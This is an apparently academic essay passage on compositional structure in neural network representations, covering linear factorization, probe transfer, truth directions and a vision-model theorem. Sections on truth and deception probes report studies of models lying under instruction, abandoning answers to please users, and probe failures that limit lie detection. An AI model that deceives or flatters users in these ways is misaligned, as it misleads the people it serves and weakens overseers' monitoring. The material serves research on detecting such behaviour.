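Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, defended networks by distinguishing two kinds of composition. Concatenative composition preserves the parts in the whole, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains "P", "&" and "Q". Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building a complex representation from its constituents and recovering those constituents from it, so the representation need not contain them.

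Van Gelder took an example from Kurt Gödel, who showed how to assign a number to every logical formula. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5. The number for "not P" is then 2³ × 3⁵, which is 1944. Anyone can recover the constituents by factoring 1944 into primes, since 2 occurs three times and 3 occurs five times. Yet neither a 3 nor a 5 appears in the numeral 1944. Van Gelder thought some networks worked this way. Jordan Pollack had built one that stored a sequence of items as a single pattern of activity and could recover them in the right order, although nothing in the pattern looked like a copy of any item.

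This reply provides structure without literal parts, but the networks it describes may still merely implement a language of thought. Aydede argued that a representational system has a language of thought if it has a combinatorial syntax and operations sensitive to that syntax, however it realises them. Whether its parts sit side by side is a detail of implementation. On this view, van Gelder's networks, if they worked as claimed, would be new and possibly exciting examples of the theory they were meant to replace. Aydede left open whether they did. David Chalmers claimed to have built a network whose operations responded to structure that its representations did not literally contain, but Aydede thought it still unknown whether this was possible in general.

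*On being systematically connectionist* lists several networks that were supposed to meet the challenge, and reports that no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print that any of them did. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether the compositional structure that researchers have found in transformers amounts to a Classical architecture.

The contrast is also less clear in transformers. Given the text "red circle", a model has one vector at "red" and another at "circle", which is a kind of concatenation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* notes that the parts of a symbol can be spread out in time, as in speech, as well as in space, so successive tokens could be literal parts. But attention soon mixes information from "red" into the vector at "circle", and if later layers use that vector to answer a question about the red circle, the vector has to encode both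 properties in one list of numbers.

Van Gelder's definition also doesn't specify who decomposes the representation. A mathematician can factorise 1944, but a machine that only copied the numeral would make no use of its factors. Likewise, a researcher may be able to recover "red" from an activation by a procedure that the network never carries out. For a network to compose representations in the sense that matters to Evans, the recoverable parts must also drive its behaviour.

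### Composition by addition

The simplest form of functional composition for vectors is addition. Suppose that each input is a combination *c* of values, one for each of several factors. A red circle has the value red for colour and the value circle for shape. Linear factorization is the case where the vector for any combination is the sum of one fixed vector for each value:

*z*(*c*) = Σᵢ *u*(*i*, *cᵢ*)

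Here *cᵢ* is the combination's value for factor *i*, and *u*(*i*, *cᵢ*) is the vector for that value. For a red circle, the formula is *z*(red, circle) = *u*(colour, red) + *u*(shape, circle). The vector *u*(colour, red) must be the same for every shape.

With ten colours and ten shapes, this formula gives 100 vectors from 20. Like Evans's rule speaker, we need only 19 of the 100, those for the ten red shapes and for circles in all ten colours, to calculate the other 81.

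The calculation needs only a two-by-two grid. Place a red circle and a red square in the top row, with a blue circle and a blue square below them. If the formula holds, the fourth corner equals the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite corner:

*z*(blue, square) = *z*(red, square) + *z*(blue, circle) − *z*(red, circle)

This equation fails in Smolensky's coffee example. If activations factorized exactly, the difference between the activations for a cup with coffee and a cup without it would equal the difference for a can with coffee and a can without it. The equation does not account for features that belong to neither coffee nor cups alone.

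Some of the literal parts that Fodor and McLaughlin demanded would also satisfy the formula. If the first hundred numbers in an activation depended only on colour and the next hundred only on shape, the activation would be a colour list followed by a shape list. Networks rarely separate properties so neatly, but the formula also allows colour and shape vectors that both contribute to every entry. In that case, we can't identify the parts from the sum alone. The vector (2, 1) is (2, 0) plus (0, 1), but it is also (1, 3) plus (1, −2). If we know which directions encode colour and which encode shape, and the two sets are independent, we can recover the parts with simple algebra.

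Even perfect factorization does not determine a unique vector for red, because we could add any vector to all the colour vectors and subtract it from all the shape vectors without changing any of the sums. The formula does determine the difference between the vectors for red and blue. Many experiments therefore compare differences, and the direction that researchers call "red" often points from another colour, or from the average colour, towards red.

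### A blue square out of place

Real activations never fit the formula exactly, so we need to measure how far they depart from it. An example with two numbers per activation makes the measures easy to check. Let the red circle be at (2, 1), the red square at (2, 3) and the blue circle at (−1, 1). Factorization predicts that the blue square is at

(2, 3) + (−1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 3).

Suppose the network actually puts it at (−0.5, 2.4). The error is (0.5, −0.6), which has a length of 0.78. We can judge its size by comparing it with the distances between the other points. The red and blue circles are 3 apart, so the error is about a quarter of that colour difference. The red circle and red square are 2 apart, so the error is nearly two-fifths of the shape difference.

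Parallelism is a measure of whether a change in one property points the same way in different contexts. In our example the change from blue to red is (3, 0) for circles and (2.5, 0.6) for squares. To compare them we take the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos θ = (3 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.6) / (3 × 2.57) ≈ 0.97

A cosine of 1 means the two differences point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. Here the angle is about 13 degrees. With more than two shapes, we can average the cosine over all pairs.

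Cosines are easy to overrate in large networks, because two vectors can be far more parallel than chance without being close to parallel. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.3 between two difference vectors would be far beyond chance. But the angle between them would still be over 70 degrees, and steering with one would mostly push the activation in directions perpendicular to the other.

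A cosine also ignores length. If the blue square were at (1, 3), the colour difference for squares would be (1, 0), parallel to the one for circles but only a third as long. The prediction for the fourth corner would be off by 2, more than twice the error in the original example.

Jacob Andreas proposed a more general measure in 2019, the tree reconstruction error. It starts from a tree for each input that specifies which parts combine and in what order. The researcher chooses a rule of composition, such as addition, and a measure of distance, *δ*. A computer then searches for the vectors for the basic parts that bring the rebuilt representations, *ẑ*(*c*), as close as possible to the network's own. The error is the average distance that remains over all *n* inputs:

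TRE = (1/*n*) Σ *δ*(*z*(*c*), *ẑ*(*c*))

For our four points, with addition as the rule and ordinary distance for *δ*, the error is about 0.2, a quarter of the 0.78 we found before for the same points. The error is smaller because the search uses the blue square when choosing the parts, so it can spread the misfit over all four corners. Predicting the blue square from the other three points, without using it to choose the parts, is the better test of whether the parts carry over to new combinations.

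The result also depends on the rule used to combine the parts. A rule flexible enough to store a separate answer for every pair of parts would reconstruct anything perfectly, just as a speaker could understand 100 sentences by memorizing what each one means. Addition is a stricter test because it can't store separate answers. But addition ignores order, so a large error could just mean that the network composes in some other way.

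Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, extend the prediction test beyond two-by-two grids. In one of their datasets, each vector represents the film preferences of users of a given gender and age band. There are 14 groups, from two genders and seven age bands. They leave out one group, find the gender and age vectors that best fit the other 13, and add the relevant two to predict the missing group's vector. They repeat this for every group. Because some fit would occur by chance, they also run the whole test with shuffled labels as a check.

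Guo and colleagues score each prediction on its squared distance from the true vector, its cosine with the true vector, and whether the true vector is the nearest one to it. Our prediction for the blue square does very well on the last two. The cosine between (−1, 3) and (−0.5, 2.4) is 0.99, and the true blue square is closer to the prediction than any of the other three points. If a paper reported only these two scores, the activations could look almost perfectly additive even though the prediction is a sizeable distance from the true vector.

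Each group's vector is also an average over its members, so a good prediction is about the average member. The prediction could be accurate even if the effect of gender varied a lot between individuals of the same age. Studies that average over many photographs of red squares have the same limitation, and the averaging may hide the kind of context dependence that Smolensky had in mind.

### Four standards

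Now suppose a researcher trains a colour probe only on the two circles. They differ only in their first number, so the natural boundary is halfway between them, at 0.5, with red above it and blue below. The red square's first number is 2 and the blue square's is −0.5, so the probe classifies both correctly, even though the blue square is well away from where factorization would put it.

A claim that a red direction "generalises to squares" could therefore mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

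| Standard | What it requires | The blue square at (−0.5, 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe fitted in one context gives correct answers in another | Met: the circle probe gets both squares right |
| Parallel | The change from blue to red points the same way in every context | Nearly met: cosine 0.97 |
| Exactly additive | Every combination is the sum of the same fixed parts | Not met: error of length 0.78 |
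| Causally interchangeable | A colour change taken from one context has the same effect on the output in another as a real change of colour | Depends on the later layers |

The ladder ranks results by how much they show about whether the network reuses its parts, not strictly by logical strength. Exact additivity guarantees parallel differences, but not that a probe will transfer. If the red square is moved to (5, 3) and the blue one to (2, 3), the four points fit the formula perfectly, but the circle probe classifies both squares as red because being square adds 3 to the number the probe uses. The red square still scores higher than the blue one, so a new boundary would separate them. When a probe fails in a new context, it is worth checking whether the direction has changed or only the boundary.

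We can test for causal interchangeability in the original example by adding the colour change for circles, (3, 0), to the blue square. This gives (2.5, 2.4), while the real red square is at (2, 3). Whether this difference matters depends on how later layers use the vector. If they classify anything with a first number above 0.5 as red and anything with a second number above 2 as square, the difference doesn't change the classification, and the altered vector still counts as a red square.

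Suppose instead that they treat something as square when its second number is more than 2 plus a fifth of its first. This rule classifies all four original shapes correctly. The threshold for the altered vector is 2.5, but its second number is only 2.4, so the network now treats it as a circle. An intervention meant to change the colour has also changed the shape. A test that checked only the colour in the network's answer would count the intervention as a success.

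Exact additivity would remove this danger, because adding the colour change would turn the blue square's vector into the red square's. But the network might still not use the colour. If no later layer responds to the first number, changing it has no effect, even though colour can be read from it perfectly. Even if later layers do use it, other tokens may still carry the information that the square is blue, so replacing the vector at one token can have less effect than actually changing the square's colour.

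Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This result only partly places grammatical number at the causal end of the ladder. It shows that the model uses the information, but it doesn't show that a change of number taken from one sentence also works in another, which interchangeability requires.

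## Whether a probe trained in one context works in another

Readability is the easiest of these standards to test, because it takes only a probe and some labelled activations. But a probe can score almost perfectly in one context and still fail in another. The inputs that researchers keep out of training determine whether a study can detect this failure.

### Withholding a condition

Suppose a researcher has thousands of photographs of red and blue circles and squares. Researchers usually train a colour probe on some photographs of all four kinds and test it on the rest. Every combination of colour and shape in the test photographs therefore also appears in the training photographs. To find out whether the probe works in a new context, she has to train it on circles alone and test it on squares.

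These tests can give very different results. Suppose a network places red circles near (1, 0, 0), blue circles near (0, 1, 0), red squares near (0, 0, 1) and blue squares near (0, 0, 0). A probe trained on all four kinds can use the weights (1, −1, 1). Both red shapes then score 1, blue circles score −1 and blue squares score 0, so a boundary at 0.5 separates the colours. A probe trained only on circles needs just the first two coordinates, so it can use the weights (1, −1, 0). Red and blue squares then both score 0, and the probe cannot separate them. The network encodes the colour of squares, but along a direction perpendicular to the one that works for circles. The probe trained on all four kinds works for both shapes because its weights are the sum of these two directions.

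Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned the stricter test into a measure called cross-condition generalization performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that looked at one of four images and then had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images without warning, so each block of trials formed a hidden context. After experiencing the change with one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change.

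To test whether the neurons encoded the context in a form that could support such inferences, the researchers trained a linear probe, which neuroscientists call a decoder, to tell the two contexts apart on some kinds of trial and then tested it on others. For example, they might train it on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones. They averaged the decoder's performance over all the ways of choosing which conditions to train on and which to withhold. They called a variable "abstract" if this average was significantly better than it would be with the conditions at random places in the space. In all three brain areas they studied, several variables were abstract at once. A linear decoder could also pick out many other groupings of the conditions from the same neurons, so a system can reuse a direction across contexts and still encode particular combinations separately.

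Ordinary decoding can work even when points are placed at random, because in a space with enough dimensions a flat boundary can split a few points in any way. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) sorted scientific abstracts by topic using language models' activations. It excluded economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, less than the number of dimensions in some of the models, so a linear classifier would have succeeded trivially.

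Studies of language models mostly report transfer as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but ranks them in reverse. Moving the boundary doesn't change the ranking, so a misplaced boundary cannot explain a low AUROC.

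### Correlates and controls

Hewitt and Liang addressed a different worry, that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, the 97 is poor evidence about the network. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small nonlinear networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the comparison is unfair because a word's part of speech can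 depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb, while its control label never does.

A probe can be highly selective even if it has found only a correlate of the target property. Suppose the red shapes in the training photographs are all brightly lit. A probe that found a direction for brightness would be highly selective, because it would score well on "red" and badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates the evidence when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, since the network may encode only something that accompanies the property in the data.

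If researchers know the correlate, they can build it into the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

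A correlate is harder to control for when nobody has noticed it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions for evaluation awareness, which are meant to show whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually obtain such a direction by averaging the activations for prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used them with the same tasks, which gave 36 directions per model. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so a researcher who varied only the tasks would have found the direction stable. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording even determined whether larger models in one family appeared more aware of being tested than smaller ones, or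 less aware.

### Truth across topics, negation and languages

Truth is a demanding test of transfer because true statements about geography and arithmetic have little else in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical conduct. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a probe trained on any one of these also worked well on the other four. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false statements about the locations of cities with an average AUROC of 0.96.

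Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies on which such probes failed. In one, the model had abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. The probes scored about 0.55 on these sets, which is close to guessing. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to cause part of the failure on lies told to please users. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies before post-training and 0.62 after it.

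Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that the model has general truth directions that probes trained on a single domain can miss. This conclusion needs more support because, as in the example of the red and blue shapes, a probe trained on everything can succeed by adding up directions that each work in one domain. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and testing the joint probe on a domain left out of its training would help settle it. Their steering experiment also gives some reason for doubt. Steering the 8B model along domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones on average, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

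A low cosine between two probes is not good evidence that they will fail on each other's data. Ying and colleagues predicted transfer much better with a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A · *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. As expected, then, a probe transfers to a new domain when it ranks the examples there much as a probe trained there would. Two probes can rank examples similarly even if they differ greatly in directions in which the data barely vary.

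Poulis and colleagues found a limit on transfer related to computation. They tested whether probes could tell if statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" were true of a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but a probe trained on similar statements about two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists.

Negation reverses some probes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10 of the 8B model, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. We would expect this if early layers encoded whether a city and a country belong together, because a negated statement is true when they don't. In the middle layers,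 the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and one that negation doesn't affect explained about 10 per cent. By layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed such failures to weaker models. Its probes carried over from plain to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a very low bar. They also used only one layer of each model. For the 8B model it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions level, so the choice of layer may explain some of that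 model's apparent weakness. Bao and colleagues do make a good case that the probes don't create the separation themselves. On one topic the probes reached 1.0 in the trained 8B model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 in the same network with random weights.

The closest evidence on languages comes from steering negation rather than from probing. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a negation direction from English sentences and used it to add or remove negation in four languages. Adding the direction worked in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it worked in 77 to 99 per cent. This suggests that some models use much of the same mechanism for negation in different languages, but a truth direction might not transfer as well.

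### Deception

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model is answering dishonestly. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained them on Google's open Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), which answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give deliberately false answers. The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway, and the probes scored those cases just like real lies. Kumar notes that the probes may have detected an intention to deceive or merely the instruction to do so.

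*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The training data paired identical answers with different instructions, so only the instructions distinguished lies from honest answers. The best probe scored 0.992 on a new dataset with the same structure, but the best score on role-play, where the lies and honest answers differed in content, was 0.706. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in deception probes' performance.

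Kumar's probes often transferred badly between kinds of deception, and sometimes their predictions were reversed. In the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted beliefs the model had indicated elsewhere. A probe's score can depend on which layer it reads. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the same kind of probe scored 0.64 on one set of lies at one layer of a model and 0.31 at another. To check for this, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the target data, but on average they did no better.

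Probes can generalize to new styles of answer if they are trained on several. Probes trained only on plain answers did much worse when the model switched to another style, such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm, and in the 27B model they fell to chance. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four styles absent from it, where they averaged 0.983. The original failure came from narrow training data, though the improved probes may still be detecting the instruction to lie.

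### A conversation that reverses the probe

Lampinen and colleagues tested a truth probe as the preceding conversation changed, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions, then rewrote each one to make the opposite answer correct, so that a probe could not succeed just by telling "yes" from "no". Some questions were generic and covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, or the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about conscious experience.

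They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded the residual stream at the word "yes" or "no". This let them measure how the model represented an answer even if it would not have given that answer itself. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that predicts the probability of a label, to 90 per cent of the generic questions. Writing φ(*q*, *a*) for the probe's score when answer *a* follows question *q*, they summarised the results in a margin:

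margin = Σᵢ [φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁺) − φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁻)]

Here *aᵢ*⁺ is the factual answer and *aᵢ*⁻ the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation later moves the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, so a misplaced boundary alone cannot make it negative.

Because of the "opposite day" reversal, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first probe had found whatever answer the model treated as correct behaviour. In ordinary contexts that is usually the factual answer, but on opposite day the model got only 11.8 per cent of the generic questions right, down from 99 per cent. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled by the facts in both cases. They also chose a layer where the probe worked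 on generic questions in both settings and in later conversations.

They then replayed a published conversation about machine consciousness, and another in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe still separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions about as well as before, but on questions about each conversation's topic, the margin between the two kinds of answer became negative. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern. It stayed at 95 per cent on general facts after either conversation, but fell from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on consciousness and from 77.8 to 0 per cent on chakras. The chakras result is more convincing because the answers to the consciousness questions are open to dispute.

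Gemma had not written these conversations, but a version of the consciousness conversation with its own replies had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Asking the model to criticise its replies at the end of the chakras conversation partly restored the margin. Stories had much less effect. The model's representations hardly changed after it told a story about a civilization inside the Sun, and changed only somewhat more after a story about a conscious model that shared its name. The conversations produced a weaker reversal in the 12B model and little change in the 4B model, perhaps because the 4B model follows long conversations less well.

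The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". With no preceding conversation, pushing the model along this direction made it favour "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it favour "no", while after the consciousness conversation the push had roughly its usual effect. The experiment does not show what steering with the factuality direction does, because that direction came from a token after the model had already committed to an answer.

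### Three readings of a reversal

The direction may encode truth at the start of the chakras conversation and something else by the end, in which case the model might still encode which answers are true along a different direction. Or the probe may never have captured truth. When no conversation precedes the question, the true answer is also the one a helpful assistant should give and the one it accepts, so the probe could have picked up any of these three properties. Lampinen and colleagues favour a third reading, that the model represents things from the point of view of the role it is playing. This fits the argument between two copies and explains why a story told as fiction has less effect than a conversation in which the model takes part.

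The role reading overlaps with the idea that the probe had the wrong label. If the direction always encoded what the current speaker believes, its meaning would be the same in every context, and "factual" would be the wrong name for it. It would still look like truth in an empty prompt, because the speaker there is a well-informed assistant.

We need speakers whose beliefs differ from the facts and whose statements differ from their beliefs to separate these possibilities. Suppose the model plays one of four characters, and someone asks whether the Earth has an edge. Each column gives the answer that should score higher if the direction tracks the property in the column's heading.

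| Character | The facts | The character's belief | What the character will say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest geographer | no | no | no |
| Lying geographer | no | no | yes |
| Honest flat-earther | no | yes | yes |
| Lying flat-earther | no | yes | no |

An empty prompt is like the honest geographer, where all the columns agree, so a probe trained only there could have found any of the three properties. Opposite day resembles the lying geographer, since the model gives false answers without playing someone who believes them. Lampinen and colleagues' first probe reversed on opposite day, as expected of a direction for what the character will say. Their second probe, trained to hold steady on opposite day, still reversed after the chakras conversation, which resembles the honest flat-earther. That result best fits the column for belief. With Ying and colleagues' dishonest speaker, a probe for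 literal truth should have scored near 0, because true statements counted as lies, and a probe for what such a speaker is expected to say should have scored near 1. Their probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

The lying flat-earther is the most informative case. If the second probe tracks the speaker's belief, "yes" should score higher even though the character will say "no". The experiment would need many topics, including questions whose true answer is "yes", and characters not used in training. If the direction matched the same column across all of them, we could say it had kept its meaning and give it a better label. If it matched the facts for some characters and beliefs for others, its meaning would depend on context. Researchers should also train a new probe for the facts on some of the characters and test it on the rest. Success would show that the model still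 represents the truth while playing a character who is wrong about it.

If researchers can find a suitable direction at a token before the character acts, they could then intervene on it to distinguish a belief from a planned answer. They could push the lying flat-earther's activations towards a round Earth and ask him to plan a voyage west. If the direction encodes what he believes, his plan should no longer avoid the edge.

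## Whether representations of combinations split into reusable parts

A color probe trained on circles can classify squares correctly even if the vector for a blue square is not the sum of a fixed vector for blue and a fixed vector for square. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that a stricter kind of success on new combinations does require such sums. They assume that a network succeeds in this stricter sense and derive the structure its vectors must have.

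### A theorem about new combinations

Uselis and colleagues describe inputs with a grid of *k* concepts. A "concept" here is a property that varies, such as colour, shape or size. Each concept takes one of *n* values, which gives *nᵏ* combinations. A fixed encoder turns an input with each combination into a vector, and a linear readout then predicts the value of every concept. For each possible value, the readout computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and it picks the value with the highest sum. In CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, the vector for the caption "a photo of a cat" can supply the weights for *cat*.

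They place three conditions on this arrangement.

- Divisibility requires the readout to leave room for every combination. Some point in the space must count as red, square and large, and likewise for all the others.
- Transferability requires a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations to classify all the combinations correctly. Any readout that does this also satisfies divisibility.
- Stability requires readouts trained on different permitted sets to agree at every input. They must assign the same probability to each value, which is more than agreeing on the likeliest one.

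The theorem covers *k* concepts with two values each. The permitted training sets are either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, one more than half the grid, or all those that consist of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single concept. Colour, shape and size give eight combinations, so the first rule permits any five. The second permits sets of four, such as a large red circle, a large blue circle, a large red square and a small red circle. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the right answer.

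Under these assumptions, the three conditions imply linear factorization. They also imply that changes in any two different concepts are perpendicular. For example, the change from blue to red is perpendicular to the change from circle to square.

The proof uses the known result that if a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from both. The weights then point along the shortest line between two regions, each made up of all weighted averages of one class's points.

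The set of four above contains only one blue thing, the large blue circle, so it must be the closest point to the colour boundary on the blue side. If we scale the scores so that the closest points on the two sides get 1 and −1, the large blue circle scores exactly −1. Other permitted sets have a different combination as the only one of its colour, and stability requires the weights to be the same for every set. Every red thing therefore scores exactly 1 for colour and every blue thing exactly −1, whatever its shape and size.

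The shortest line from the large blue circle to the region spanned by the three red things might end at the large red circle, or part of the way from there towards the large red square. In the second case, following the line would raise the score for *square*. The same argument applies to a set in which the large red circle is the only red thing. The shortest line from it to the blue region has the same length and runs in exactly the opposite direction, so following it would have to lower the score for *square*. But this line starts at a circle, and any square in the blue region could only raise that score. Neither line can therefore change the score, so each line ends at the other circle.

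Turning blue into red therefore moves the vector by 2*w*/‖*w*‖², where *w* is the weight vector for colour. This movement is the same for every shape and size, which is linear factorization. Since the colour score does not change when a circle becomes a square, *w* must be perpendicular to the change in shape, which gives the second conclusion.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts. If the vectors are additive and the changes are perpendicular, readouts trained on any of the permitted sets will satisfy all three conditions. Additivity alone is not enough. In the earlier example, the four points were perfectly additive, but a circle probe classified both squares as red. The colour change there was (3, 0) and the shape change was (3, 2), which are far from perpendicular.

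Linear readouts need at least *k* dimensions to classify every combination of *k* concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations. Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, but linear readouts cannot then distinguish every combination of those features.

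### What the theorem depends on

The proof depends mostly on stability, as a small example shows. Put a blue circle at (−1, 0), a red circle at (1, 0), a blue square at (−1.5, 2) and a red square at (1.5, 2). With two concepts, the permitted training sets are any three of the four points. Whichever three we choose, the colour and shape readouts classify the missing point correctly, so transferability holds. But the points are not additive, because factorization would put the red square at (0.5, 2), one unit from its actual position.

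The example violates only stability. If we train the colour readout without the red square, the red circle scores 1. If we train it without the red circle, the boundary tilts and the red circle scores only a third. The readout still classifies it as red, but with less confidence. Most people would say a network with these four vectors generalises perfectly to new combinations, so the "requires" in the paper's title is true only if generalisation is defined strictly.

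Uselis and colleagues accept part of this. They construct sets of vectors that linear readouts classify without error, even though sums of parts fit the vectors badly. They also call stability an idealisation that real models may meet only approximately, and they leave the approximate case to future work. Until someone proves that nearly stable readouts need nearly additive vectors, we can't use the theorem to make a definite prediction about a real network.

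The linear readout is a more reasonable assumption, because a flexible readout could memorise the answers. But it limits the theorem to the vectors just before the final linear step, since Uselis and colleagues count any earlier nonlinear layers as part of the encoder. A network could entangle colour and shape through most of its layers and separate them only at the end, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are separate in the middle layers, where steering experiments usually intervene.

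The proof also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the readout is retrained, whereas developers train an encoder once on one large dataset. It represents each combination with a single vector, although photographs of red squares differ from one another in many ways.

### How additive vision models are

Uselis and colleagues measured factorization in CLIP and several successors, in Google's similar SigLIP models, and in Meta's DINO models, which learn from images without captions. They used three image datasets, each of which includes every combination of the properties that vary in it. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and position. MPI3D contains photographs of objects that vary in seven ways, including camera height. PUG-Animal contains computer-generated animals with different backgrounds, sizes and textures.

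They estimated a vector for each value by averaging the embeddings of all the images that have it. They then added the vectors for each image's values and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in the embeddings that these sums explain. They kept only the part of each embedding that linear probes for these properties use, and rescaled it so that it varied equally in every direction. Without the rescaling, *R*² can be high because of one strong property even when another fails. In their artificial example, the vectors carry no information about the second of two concepts, yet *R*² is 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564 with it.

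Trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. Sums of parts therefore explain about half the variation in the trained models. Uselis and colleagues found that the remainder is spread over many directions, with none dominant, and infer that it has no structure. I don't think this follows, because a separate adjustment for each pairing of shape and position would also be spread over many directions.

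In dSprites, the listed properties determine the image, so anything the sums don't explain must come from interactions between the properties.

The changes for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 (about 83 to 85 degrees), compared with 0.32 in the random network. Directions for different values of the same concept, such as *small* and *large*, had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.55. This second figure does not measure whether the same change of size is parallel in two contexts.

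Uselis and colleagues compared factorization with performance by training probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and testing them on combinations absent from training. On all three datasets, models with a higher *R*² classified the unseen combinations more accurately. The pattern held when they varied the training share from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, although it flattened where most models were near maximum accuracy. It also held on PUG-Animal and on a collection of images of unusual adjective-noun pairs when they used captions instead of trained probes.

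This correlation is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because a random tenth of the grid is not a training set the theorem permits, and most of the concepts have more than two values. The correlation also compares different models, so better training might raise both scores independently. To show that accuracy depends on factorization, an experiment would have to change the factorization of a single model and find that its accuracy changes.

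### Sentences, words and pieces of words

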